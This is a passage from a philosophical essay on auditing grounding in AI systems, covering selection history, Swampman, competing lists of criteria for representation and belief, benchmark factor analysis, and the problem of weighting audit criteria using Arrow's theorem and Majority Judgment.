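But his conditions are so broad that they also cover the brightness of an imaginary planet whose black and white daisies regulate its temperature. Anyone who adopts Garson's population requirement will want more, such as evidence that circuits inside the network compete. So the dispute is partly about how to use the word "selection".

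Even if gradient descent does select, finding out what it selects for is a harder problem. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains this with a toy that sorts balls by passing them through holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls but selects them for being small.

The audited word vectors may be a case of this. Scrambling which vector goes with which word reduces their agreement with human ratings to about chance, so the learned assignment contributes now. But training rewarded the vectors only for predicting which words occur near each other, never for agreeing with the raters. Quigley and Maynard suggest that word co-occurrence and the ratings could both reflect people's linguistic competence. Agreement with the ratings would then be like the green colour. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies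 a version of Millikan's approach to one algorithm for producing word vectors and argues for a compatible conclusion, that the vectors describe the contexts in which words appear.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives a similar warning about models whose internal states match the structure of the world. A model might arrange colour words much as people arrange colours, but only because people's use of the words has the same structure. If that pattern of use explains the model's success, the match with colours is a by-product. The match would look the same if it did explain the success, so observing it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

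### Retraining as a test of history

Neural networks have an advantage over animals here because developers can retrain them with something changed. Quigley and Maynard propose retraining the simulated agent with a reward that depends only on the landmark, so that RED NORTH would earn the most at (8, 8) instead of (8, 9). If the retrained agent stopped using direction words, this would be evidence that the original reward explains why the first agent uses them. If it still used them, the auditor would have to look for another explanation, such as the network's design.

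Identifying which part of the reward mattered would require a further comparison. Training might have kept the mechanism because it brought the agent closer to the right point, whether or not it ever earned the bonus for ending within 0.5 units.

For word vectors, the proposed control is to retrain on text whose co-occurrence patterns no longer match the human ratings. This is harder to set up because the altered text must still be usable for training. It would also require a model of how this training procedure keeps or loses what it has learned. Quigley and Maynard have run neither control.

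Removing a reward from the start of training shows whether it is needed to produce a mechanism. To test whether the reward keeps the mechanism in place, a developer could continue training the finished agent without it. Even then, the mechanism might survive because nothing removes it, since gradient descent leaves a weight alone if changing it has no effect on the error.

Several training runs from different random starting points would be necessary in any case. These take little compute for an agent with a six-word vocabulary. For the largest language models, even one extra training run can be far too expensive, and outside auditors may not have records of the first.

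### Swampman

In his 1987 paper "Knowing One's Own Mind", Donald Davidson raised the question of why history should matter if the mechanism works. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree's molecules form an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Yet Davidson holds that Swampman can't mean what he did by "house", because it never learned the word, and can't recognize his friends, because it has never met them.

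An audit would give Swampman and Davidson the same results for accuracy, robustness and composition. Switching off the same part of either brain would have the same effect. They would differ only in provenance and selection history.

Millikan had already described an accidental double of this sort in 1984 and accepted that it would have no beliefs. Her position is consistent, but many people find it hard to accept that someone who can give them directions to the station has no beliefs. Others try to keep the theory and avoid the conclusion. In the forum discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant would credit the double's thoughts with meaning because they are best understood as optimized to match the world, much as a grandmaster's moves are best explained by a desire to win. Another replies that the thoughts have not been optimized, and that treating them as if they had been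 gives up the idea that history determines meaning. I think the reply is right, because the first view may be a good theory of meaning but no longer needs a selection history.

A less drastic option is to require less history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Nicholas Shea's theory for AI systems because it relaxes the evolutionary requirement and gives weight to how later parts of a system use a state. In Shea's theory, functions can also come from learning and from contributions to survival. Swampman would therefore have no functions at the moment of the lightning strike, but it could begin to acquire them once it had acted and learned from the results. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) goes further and argues against relying on causal histories to explain what AI systems represent.

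History is useful evidence of how a system will behave because auditors almost never know exactly how the system works now. If they did, history would add nothing to their predictions, as Swampman shows. A colour detector that training kept because it helped in thousands of varied kitchens will probably work in the next one, but an auditor has much less reason to expect this of a detector that has been right ten times by luck.

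### A formal interpreter

A more realistic system raises the same question. Suppose a programmer writes the correct point for each of the agent's six words and adds an instruction to sum the two points in any command. This formal interpreter does better than the trained agent on every measurement below, but it does worse on past selection.

| | Agent trained by reward | Formal interpreter |
|---|---|---|
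| Largest error on a word | 0.098 | 0 |
| Largest error on a command | 0.580 | 0 |
| Largest compositional deviation | 0.670 | 0 |
| Withheld commands that pass | 1 of 2 | Both |
| Fall in success without the direction | 0.875 | 1 |
| Provenance | Learned | Designed |
| Selection history | Uncertified | None |

The perfect scores are not very informative because the programmer copied the standard into the interpreter, so an audit of the interpreter's accuracy compares the standard with itself. Such an audit could reveal a typing error, but it could not show that the program had learned anything about landmarks. This is a good reason to record provenance alongside accuracy.

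The missing selection history is less clearly a further defect. Suppose the programmer had tried ten sets of coordinates on a real robot and kept the one that worked. The final program could be identical to the original, but the programmer would have selected its entries for their success. The program still wouldn't have learned anything itself, so its provenance would be unchanged. A user who wants the robot to reach the red landmark has no reason to prefer either program. Someone who agrees with Millikan will say that only the tested program has entries whose function is to guide the robot to the landmarks.

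### How the verdicts changed

In the 2025 version of their paper, Quigley and Maynard were more willing to grant a selection history. They said that human language met all the criteria and called it "the paradigmatic grounded system". They supported this by noting that children who call a cat a dog are corrected, but said they had made no measurements. They expected language models to have a suitable history for linguistic tasks, provided that an internal mechanism could be shown to contribute to success. They thought that text alone was not enough for tasks in the world.

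The 2026 version lists the human entries as unmeasured and leaves selection history uncertified in both of Quigley and Maynard's audits. The change is clearest for the word vectors. They come from training on language, the audit tests them on a linguistic task, and switching off the learned assignment has a large effect. That might have been enough under the looser reasoning of 2025, but the 2026 version also requires evidence that the effect in the audit is the one that training selected.

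An "uncertified" selection history may still exist. The simulated agent quite likely uses direction words because doing so earned it more reward. The formal interpreter has no such history, since by stipulation nobody selected anything. Giving both a "fail" would mistake a lack of evidence about the agent's history for evidence that it has none.

Under the stricter standard, it may be easier to certify the learning history of a small neural network than that of a person, even though people are the usual model for grounding. It is widely accepted that children learn words partly because using them correctly is rewarding, but no researcher can raise the same child twice with different rewards to test this.

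### Degrees of history

Evidence about a mechanism's history varies in strength, and so does selection itself. Twenty successful retraining experiments are stronger evidence than one. In nature, a trait may affect survival a lot or hardly at all, and selection for it can fade when the environment changes. Training can likewise depend heavily on a mechanism for the first thousand steps and very little after that.

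A developer could measure this in the agent by making direction count for none, a quarter, half or all of its usual share of the reward, and seeing how the use of direction words changes. The result would be a curve rather than a yes-or-no answer.

A report should state confidence and strength separately. Suppose one auditor is 90% sure that an effect accounts for a tenth of the reason training kept a mechanism, and another is 10% sure that it accounts for the whole reason. Multiplying confidence by strength gives nearly the same result for both, 0.09 and 0.10. But the first auditor has good evidence of weak selection while the second has poor evidence of strong selection, so more experiments would help the second far more.

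### Contrastive and interactive training

Quigley and Maynard also propose comparing contrastively trained systems with interactively trained ones. Contrastive training, as in OpenAI's CLIP, adjusts a model so that matching images and captions get similar vectors and mismatched ones get different vectors. An interactively trained system acts and learns from what happens next. In 2025 they suggested that contrastive training makes a model more accurate about the world but, without interaction, doesn't guarantee the right causal basis.

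For a fair test, the two systems should have the same design and be about equally accurate in ordinary scenes. The auditor could then move the mugs to unusual places, measure success, and switch off the mechanism for colour in each system. If the interactive system kept more of its accuracy and had a larger average causal effect, that would support the proposal on present contribution. Testing the historical part would also require retraining the systems, for example with rewards that no longer depended on colour.

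Even this design has a serious confound. A robot that moves around sees each mug from many angles, so it might do better because of its images rather than its actions. Richard Held and Alan Hein addressed this problem in a 1963 experiment with pairs of kittens. In each pair, one kitten walked in a harness that moved the other along in a small gondola, so both had similar visual experience. Only the active kittens developed normal visually guided movement. The equivalent here would be a third system that trains on recordings of the interactive robot's views and movements but never controls the robot.

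Existing robot models are candidates for the interactive side, but comparing them with CLIP would not isolate the effect of interaction. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which are trained on images, language, the robot's bodily states and sequences of actions. They argue that such training selects some internal states for helping the robot change the world in the intended way. But these models also differ from CLIP in data and design, and the action sequences may come from recordings of someone else's success. A robot that learns only from such recordings is closer to the kitten carried in the gondola than to the one that walked.

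## Which criteria belong on the list

Whoever chooses what an audit measures partly decides how well a system will do. The simulated agent looks reliable if the auditor never tests it on a withheld command, and a formal interpreter with copied meanings outscores it on every criterion if the auditor ignores where mechanisms come from. A critic can therefore object that a list of criteria only reflects the interests of the people who wrote it. This objection is harder to dismiss because researchers have recently proposed several different lists for language models.

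### Four rival lists

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants to know when part of a model represents a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess such explanations, Harding proposes three criteria:

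- **Information:** the model's internal states carry information about parts of speech, so that a probe can recover them.
- **Use:** the model does its task worse if someone removes that information.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state can get a word's part of speech wrong.

She calls these "building blocks" for a theory of representation and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient. She also sidesteps the grounding problem by letting the researcher stipulate the task.

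Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for internal states that play the role of beliefs. Their four criteria are:

- **Accuracy:** the state marks claims as true or false correctly, at least on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a claim makes no difference.
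- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and people.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state. If someone edits it so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that all four criteria come in degrees, and that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to treat the state as a belief.

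In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) asks more generally when an internal state represents anything at all, and gives four conditions that are together sufficient. Yetman illustrates them with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets. Its owner can exploit that information, and using the paper to soak up spilled milk would not count as doing so. Exploiting the information lets the owner get around reliably, even if conditions change a little. Finally, the map is one of the causes of the route the owner takes.

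Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, is concerned with whether a system can catch its own new mistakes. He assesses a whole "arrangement", which consists of a model and any tools, records, sensors and people that can affect its output. His profile records the routes by which facts reach the arrangement, such as perception, records and measurement, and which routes can check which others. He then assesses five graded features:

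- **Target access:** changes in the relevant facts reach the arrangement.
- **Detectability:** the arrangement can register that something is wrong.
- **Independence:** whatever does the checking doesn't simply repeat the original error.
- **Attribution:** the problem is specific enough to guide a response.
- **Effective uptake:** the arrangement can change its output for the better, in time.

All five features must be present to some extent. If an independent monitor correctly warns that a thermometer has drifted, but everyone ignores the warnings, the arrangement has the first four features but corrects nothing. Reynolds therefore rejects a weighted score. He ranks one arrangement above another only if it does at least as well on every feature and better on at least one.

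The table compares these lists with Quigley and Maynard's.

| | Quigley and Maynard | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Yetman | Reynolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Grounding | Representation of properties of the input | Belief | Representation in general | Correction of new errors |
| Connection with the facts | Accuracy | Information | Accuracy | Information | Target access |
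| Effect on behaviour | Causal contribution | Use | Use | Exploitability, behaviour, role | Effective uptake |
| Reliability when conditions change | Robustness | None | Uniformity, across subjects | Part of "behaviour" | Tested by changing conditions |
| Combination | Compositional deviation, systematicity | None | Coherence, across logical combinations | None | None |
| History | Selection history | None | None | None | Lasting effects of past corrections |
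| Error | Measured as inaccuracy | Misrepresentation | Misrepresentation is redundant | Misrepresentation is unnecessary | Detectability, independence, attribution |
| Degrees | Yes, for most measurements | Success means passing a threshold | Yes, for all four | Each condition holds or doesn't | Yes, for all five |

All five lists include some connection with the facts and some effect on behaviour. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the lists were independent, but Harding and Yetman both draw on Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare their criteria with Harding's.

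The purpose of each list helps explain what it omits. Harding doesn't need a coherence criterion, because grammatical number doesn't have to obey the laws of logic. Beliefs have to obey them at least roughly, so Herrmann and Levinstein include coherence. None of the four rival lists has a criterion for what Lyre calls social grounding, although Reynolds counts feedback from people as a possible route to grounding.

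Quigley and Maynard have no criterion for correcting errors. Reynolds gives the example of a calibrated instrument and a text-only model that both correctly output "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". Only the instrument's answer would change if the sample did. An audit of accuracy would reveal this difference if it included enough different samples, but it wouldn't show whether anyone could detect and repair an error in the instrument. Reynolds argues that a system can be grounded even if no one can correct its errors, which suggests reporting error correction separately.

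### Disputes over errors and tasks

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. If BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb, editing the relevant state to represent a noun should help BERT judge the sentence correctly.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider the misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, since any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. Yetman rejects the criterion, arguing that whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain success or failure. Someone with a good map can reliably fail by reading the compass backwards, and someone whose map has only the highways right can reliably succeed by staying on them.

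These examples count against Harding's reason for the criterion more than against the criterion itself, which requires only that errors be possible and which both maps meet. Yetman also argues, more directly, that knowledge is a representational state, but nobody can know something false. Harding could answer that the state in someone's head could still have been false in other circumstances, and would then not have counted as knowledge. If so, the possibility of error remains a plausible condition for being about something, as with the slow clock. But it is a poor thing to measure, because it doesn't distinguish a system that is often wrong from one that rarely is.

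Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, or between any other two points in the city. If researchers credit the owner with a separate representation for each journey, they lose this general explanation.

An auditor can accept the point and still test one task at a time. Quigley and Maynard attach every result to a declared context, type of meaning and population, much as Harding attaches hers to a task. If the same internal state guides behaviour in many tasks, that is evidence for the general claim Yetman wants. An auditor who starts with the general claim could easily overlook a task where the state does not guide behaviour.

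These disputes leave room for choice, but some choices are still better than others. Reynolds answers the charge that his list depends on human interests by arguing that interests can determine which question we ask without determining the answer. A doctor and a tailor take different measurements of the same person because they have different jobs. The doctor's interests explain why she measures blood pressure, but they don't determine whether it predicts strokes. Similarly, an auditor's purpose can determine which criteria to consider, and evidence can then show which are useful.

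### Criteria that come apart

Each extra criterion requires more tests, which are worthwhile only if systems that do well on one criterion can do badly on another. Herrmann and Levinstein describe such a case from their earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on a model's internal states to classify statements as true or false, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were highly accurate, but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%.

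So the probes met the criterion of accuracy but not that of coherence. They had presumably found something that accompanies truth in simple positive sentences, such as being a familiar statement. The result shows that probes, and the states they pick out, can meet one criterion without meeting the other. It doesn't show that the model itself was incoherent, because the model may have represented the truth of negated sentences in some other way.

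Shahid and Rothe's puzzle-solving models show how much two systems can differ even when they recognize digits equally well. The "grounding-only" model and the full model, which also learned to reason in several steps, both recognized the digits from training about 95% of the time. Shahid and Rothe then tested both models on three kinds of new puzzle.

| What was new | Grounding-only model | Full model |
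|---|---|---|
| The digits in the clues | 4 of 50 solved (8%) | 31 of 50 solved (62%) |
| Arithmetic rules, as in KenKen | 22% | 52% |
| Longer chains of reasoning | 4% | 36% |

These rates average 11.3% for the grounding-only model and 50.0% for the full model, although Shahid and Rothe report 51.2% for the full model. The two models did equally well at recognition but not at generalization, although the grounding-only model's one-step training may account for part of the gap.

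Neither model could name the new digits but, more surprisingly, the full model solved most of the puzzles that contained them. Shahid and Rothe explain that its internal states differed for different digits, so it could distinguish a 7 from an 8 without being able to identify either. That is enough to apply a rule against repeating a digit. An audit that tested only naming would have given both models the same near-zero result.

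A third model was given the correct symbols and learned only the reasoning. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the puzzle's rules and 0.40 for step-by-step reasoning, while the full model scored 0.76 and 0.85. Shahid and Rothe take this as evidence that grounding is necessary, which is strange because the third model already had the correct symbols. The result fits better with their other suggestion, that learning from noisy images made the full model's reasoning more robust.

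### Ratings, associations and the senses

Accuracy can also vary between types of meaning. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by language models. The human ratings came from two surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people, and covered features such as a word's emotional tone and how strongly people associate it with each sense and with bodily movement. According to PolyU, the Hong Kong university behind the study, the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini.

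The models matched people best on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less well on sensory features, and least on movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual features. In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) see such comparisons as a way to separate what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute.

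This result supports separate scores for different types of meaning, since an average would hide the weakness on movement. It less clearly shows a lack of grounding. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* notes that Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' sensory and movement ratings by training them on some of the human ratings. Those models learned more about how people answer a questionnaire, but they never touched or lifted anything. Like the formal interpreter, they show that a system can match a standard because someone gave it part of that standard.

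In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found that even the same type of meaning can give very different results in different tasks. They tested 21 language models on abstract words. In two experiments, the models listed properties or situations they associated with a word. "Art", for example, might suggest a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or the word "creativity". Other models sorted these answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion, social life and verbal association, and the researchers measured whether models and people used each category for the same words. In a third experiment, the models rated how strongly they associated words with given dimensions, such as colour, emotion or morality.

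The human ceiling in the table is the correlation to expect between two groups of people.

| Task | Words | Best model's correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 293 | About 0.38 | About 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 235 | About 0.37 | About 0.92 |
| Rating words on 14 dimensions | 751 | About 0.76 | About 0.87 |

In the first experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 0.301, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.264 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.256. All three gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states less often. The models' answers were also more like each other's than like people's. The choice of coder can't explain the gap, because replacing the main AI coder with human coders changed the correlation by only 0.014 on average.

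Differences in the words tested don't explain the contrast between the tasks either. On the 93 words that the rating task shared with the first experiment, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling for ratings but only 31.8% for listing properties. Larger models were better at rating words, but not reliably better at listing properties as people do.

Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal features of two small Gemma models. The models rated sensory dimensions poorly, but some of their internal features tracked the human ratings better than their answers did. The models therefore had at least some of the information but did not fully use it in their answers. Harding, Herrmann and Levinstein, and Yetman all draw this distinction between information and use.

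The size of the gap is weaker evidence about whether the models' words refer to anything, since two people from different cultures might list different properties for "honour" and still both understand the word. Chatbot training may also widen the gap by teaching models to answer in a more dictionary-like style. Versions without that training were moderately closer to people, although the gap remained.

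### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed leaderboard results for more than 1,200 models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. If the same were true of grounding, a single number would convey most of the information in a profile.

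Some analyses find more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found a dominant dimension of general capability and a smaller one it nicknamed "Claudiness" because Claude models did well on agentic tasks but less well on vision and mathematics.

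A simple model shows what one factor implies. Suppose that system i's score on test j is

score(i, j) = λⱼgᵢ + sᵢⱼ

where gᵢ is the system's general ability, λⱼ is how strongly test j depends on that ability, and sᵢⱼ is everything specific to that system and test. If scores and abilities are on standard scales and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Two tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

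Even a high correlation leaves room for exceptions. If accuracy and robustness had a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of robustness among equally accurate systems would still be √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 times that among all systems. With normally distributed scores, about one in seven systems with above-average accuracy would have below-average robustness, though often only slightly. Someone choosing a chatbot may be able to ignore these exceptions, but they matter to a person whose kitchen robot is one of them.

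The correlation also depends on which systems the researcher includes. Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabularies grow with age, but among children of the same age, foot size is a poor predictor of vocabulary. A leaderboard that mixes small old models with large new ones could likewise make separate abilities look like one and hide any differences among today's best models.

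The evidence also doesn't match the criteria. Most benchmarks count correct answers, so a common factor mainly shows that accuracy in one subject goes with accuracy in another. It doesn't show that accurate models also have the right causal basis or combine their own meanings by a consistent rule. One measurement, the property-listing task, seems to fall outside the common factor, since larger and generally stronger models did not reliably do better on it.

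For one number to replace a profile, the rest of the profile must add nothing once that number is known. If Y is an outcome that matters, such as whether a robot will succeed in a new kitchen, this means that

Pr(Y | g, profile) = Pr(Y | g)

This must hold for the systems under comparison and for the outcomes their users care about. If people also use the number to guide repairs, it must predict the effects of changing a system. Training that improves accuracy should then improve everything else that affects success, in line with the single number. Shahid and Rothe's results suggest otherwise, because their two models recognized familiar digits equally well but differed greatly on new puzzles.

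A single score could still be enough for a narrower purpose. A company that uses an unmodified model to answer ordinary questions might find that overall accuracy predicts customer satisfaction as well as any profile would.

### Prediction as the test of a list

Reynolds turns this condition into a test of his own list. Before seeing any results, a researcher fixes the list and a simpler alternative, then uses each to predict the results for new combinations of systems and tasks. If the alternative predicts them equally well, the list can no longer be defended as useful for prediction, and researchers may not reclassify the systems afterwards to save it.

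One of his proposed experiments gives a medical model retrieval, to look up guidelines and records, and a measurement tool, which provides current readings from a patient. Retrieval should mainly help with questions that depend on records, and measurement with questions that depend on the patient's present condition. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against treating retrieval and measurement as separate routes.

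Success in this experiment would not be enough, because a simpler theory predicts the same pattern. On that theory, a system simply does better when it receives more of the information a task requires. To distinguish the theories, Reynolds proposes comparing two checkers that have the same information and accuracy but differ in how much their errors overlap with the model's.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Each checker also gets 100 wrong, and a person settles every disagreement between the model and the checker.

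| | Similar checker | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors that the checker repeats | 80 | 20 |
| Model's errors that it exposes | 20 | 80 |
| Correct answers that it disputes | 20 | 80 |
| Cases for the person to settle | 40 | 160 |

The independent checker exposes four times as many errors but also creates four times as much work. A rival account based only on the information each checker receives predicts no difference. A more elaborate rival could predict the difference by including how much the errors overlap, but it would then contain one of Reynolds's own criteria under another name. He acknowledges that a sufficiently flexible measure of "usable information" can fit any result, so the rival must also be fixed in advance.

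Reynolds has not yet run these tests on real systems. His simulations check only whether the method of comparison can produce the correct result. In one simulated world, the list has an advantage by design. In another, a simpler model is enough. In a third, the list describes how the outcomes arise, but measurements are too noisy for it to be useful in practice. In the fourth, it predicts repairs better but doesn't help anyone choose a better intervention.

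Quigley and Maynard's criteria need a similar test, and two audits are too few to provide one. For example, the simulated agent's good results on single words and practised commands did not predict that it would fail RED WEST. Measuring systematicity exposes the problem, but a measurement made on RED WEST itself describes the failure instead of predicting it.

A fairer test would use many agents, trained in different ways, and a language of 100 commands. The auditor could train each agent on 70 commands, use another 15 to complete the agent's profile, and use the profile to predict its success on the last 15. The auditor could then compare these predictions with simpler ones based only on the agent's overall success rate on the first 85 commands. The auditor could also remove one criterion at a time to find out which ones improve the predictions.

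If removing selection history from the list made no difference to how well we could predict what a system will do, an engineer would have a good reason to drop it. A follower of Millikan would still keep it, because Millikan's theory requires a history.

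## Combining the criteria: the problem of weights

Even with a good list of criteria, an auditor may be unable to tell which of two systems is better grounded, because each may do better on some criteria. The usual solution is to weight each criterion and add up the weighted scores. Suppose an auditor scores two robots on each criterion from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| | Accuracy | Causal basis | Robustness | Composition |
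|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Robot B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Robot A leads by 0.2 on three criteria, and robot B leads by 0.5 on causal basis. Their ranking depends on how the auditor combines the scores.

| Rule | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.650 | 0.625 | A |
| Average with 0.4 for causal basis and 0.2 for each of the others | 0.56 | 0.64 | B |
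| Geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) | 0.56 | 0.62 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Number of criteria on which the robot leads | 3 | 1 | A |

If causal basis has a weight of w and the other criteria share the remaining 1 − w, A's lead in the weighted average is

0.2(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.2 − 0.7w

A and B tie when w is 2/7, or about 0.29. A ranks first below that weight, and B ranks first above it. It doesn't matter how the remaining weight is divided among the other three criteria, because A leads by the same amount on each.

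The ranking under equal weights depends on how the auditor divides up the list of criteria. Suppose the auditor splits causal basis into present contribution and selection history, and each robot gets the same score on both as it had for causal basis as a whole. With five criteria now weighted equally, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.64. B moves into first place, although neither robot has changed, because causal basis now carries two-fifths of the weight.

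Considering every possible set of weights doesn't avoid the problem. If all combinations of four weights are equally likely, A comes first in 64% of them. After the auditor splits causal basis into two criteria, A comes first in only 32%.

### Weights and scales

Weights determine how large a gain on one criterion must be to make up for a loss on another. If accuracy and causal basis have the same weight, a gain of 0.1 on one makes up for a loss of 0.1 on the other. Whether that is reasonable depends on what 0.1 represents on each scale.

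Suppose the causal score is the fall in the robot's success rate when the auditor switches a mechanism off. The robot can still guess among the four mugs, so this score can be at most 0.75. An auditor might sensibly divide the scores by 0.75, so that the best possible score is 1. This raises A's causal score from 0.20 to 0.27 and B's from 0.70 to 0.93. With equal weights, A now averages 0.667 and B averages 0.683, so B comes first. The causal weight above which B ranks first has fallen from 0.29 to 0.23. A weight of 0.25 therefore has no fixed meaning until the auditor declares the scale.

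The results of a real audit are even harder to add. For the simulated agent that learned from rewards, the largest error on a single word is 0.098 units of distance, systematicity is 1/2, and the success rate falls by 0.875 without the direction word. A low number is good for the first measurement, and a high number is good for the other two. If the units were metres, changing them to centimetres would turn 0.098 into 9.8 and leave the other two numbers unchanged. Robustness is a curve, so the auditor would have to pick a point on it.

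The agent's selection history has no score because it is uncertified. Leaving a criterion out of an average has the same effect as giving it the average of the system's other scores. If nobody had assessed the two robots' causal basis, A would score 0.8, as if its causal basis were excellent, and B would score 0.6.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Quigley and Maynard raised the possibility of adding up distances across types of meaning:

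d = α d_ext + β d_inf + γ d_soc

The three distances are for extensional, inferential and social meaning, and α, β and γ are their weights. They left the idea for future work. It would combine types of meaning rather than criteria, but it has the same difficulty. The error in a robot's outline of a mug can be at most 1, while a social distance might be the number of questions needed to clear up a misunderstanding. With equal weights, three such questions would count for more than missing the mug completely.

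### Criteria as voters

An auditor could try to avoid scales by only ranking the systems on each criterion. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, examines this approach for scientific theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that no single way of weighing these is correct. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories.

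This allows him to apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four conditions. Applied to an audit, they are:

- The rule produces an overall ranking, whatever the rankings on the individual criteria.
- A system that beats another on every criterion also beats it overall.
- No single criterion always decides the result.
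- The overall order of two systems depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

A points system shows why the last condition matters. If the better of A and B on each criterion gets one point, A wins by 3 to 1. Now suppose we add three systems that do worse than both on accuracy, robustness and composition, but fall between them on causal basis. First place on each criterion earns 4 points, second place earns 3, and so on down to 0. A gets 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 12 points, and B gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13. B overtakes A because we added three systems that are worse than B on every criterion.

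Majority voting avoids this, but it can produce a cycle instead of an overall ranking. Suppose one criterion ranks three systems P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three criteria put P above Q, two put Q above R, and two put R above P.

The philosopher Michael Morreau objects to applying the first condition to theories, because a theory could not have been simpler than it is. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) answers that scientists still need a rule they can use for many different sets of theories. The same reply works for auditors, because they can't know how future systems will perform.

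Okasha's solution comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who replaced rankings with numbers. There must also be some way to compare a gain on one criterion with a loss on another. Many rules then meet all four of Arrow's conditions, so Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem leads back to Kuhn's. In the robot example, the weighted averages, the geometric mean and the lowest score all meet the four conditions but do not all put the same robot first.

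In some fields a theory supplies the rule for combining criteria. Bayesians judge a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by the probability it gives to the evidence. A hypothesis with values of 0.3 and 0.2 beats one with values of 0.1 and 0.5, by 0.06 to 0.05. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much robustness makes up for a missing causal basis.

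Some audit results are already the same kind of number, but this doesn't help much with choosing weights. Systematicity and the fall in success are both based on proportions, so we can say that 0.875 on one is more than 0.5 on the other. Okasha points out that such comparisons are meaningful only in a technical sense. They don't show that a point on one scale matters as much as a point on the other.

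Other criteria may not be numerical. An auditor can rank a system's own learning above imported weights as a source of its mechanisms, but can't easily measure how far apart they are. Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024) discusses how to combine ranked criteria with numerical ones. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to make this impossible under plausible conditions. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too strict a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view allows many ways to combine the criteria. If they are right, an auditor can still produce an overall ranking from mixed scales, but again has to choose among several rules.

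Boyer-Kassem suggests using the same grades, such as "good" and "fair", for every criterion. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* makes a similar proposal. Boyer-Kassem's preferred rule, Majority Judgment, compares the middle grades first. If we treat the robots' scores as grades, A's middle two are 0.7 and 0.8, while B's are 0.6 and 0.7, so A wins. A would still win if its causal score were zero. The rule limits the effect of any single grade, which helps when that grade is mistaken but is a drawback when it reflects a serious fault.

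Grades don't remove the need for weights either. In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 gives these grades:

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

Both theories have a middle grade of "good". Ptolemy's wins the tie because its other grades are closer together, but Copernicus's wins if simplicity counts double.

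### If "grounded" is a word like "healthy"

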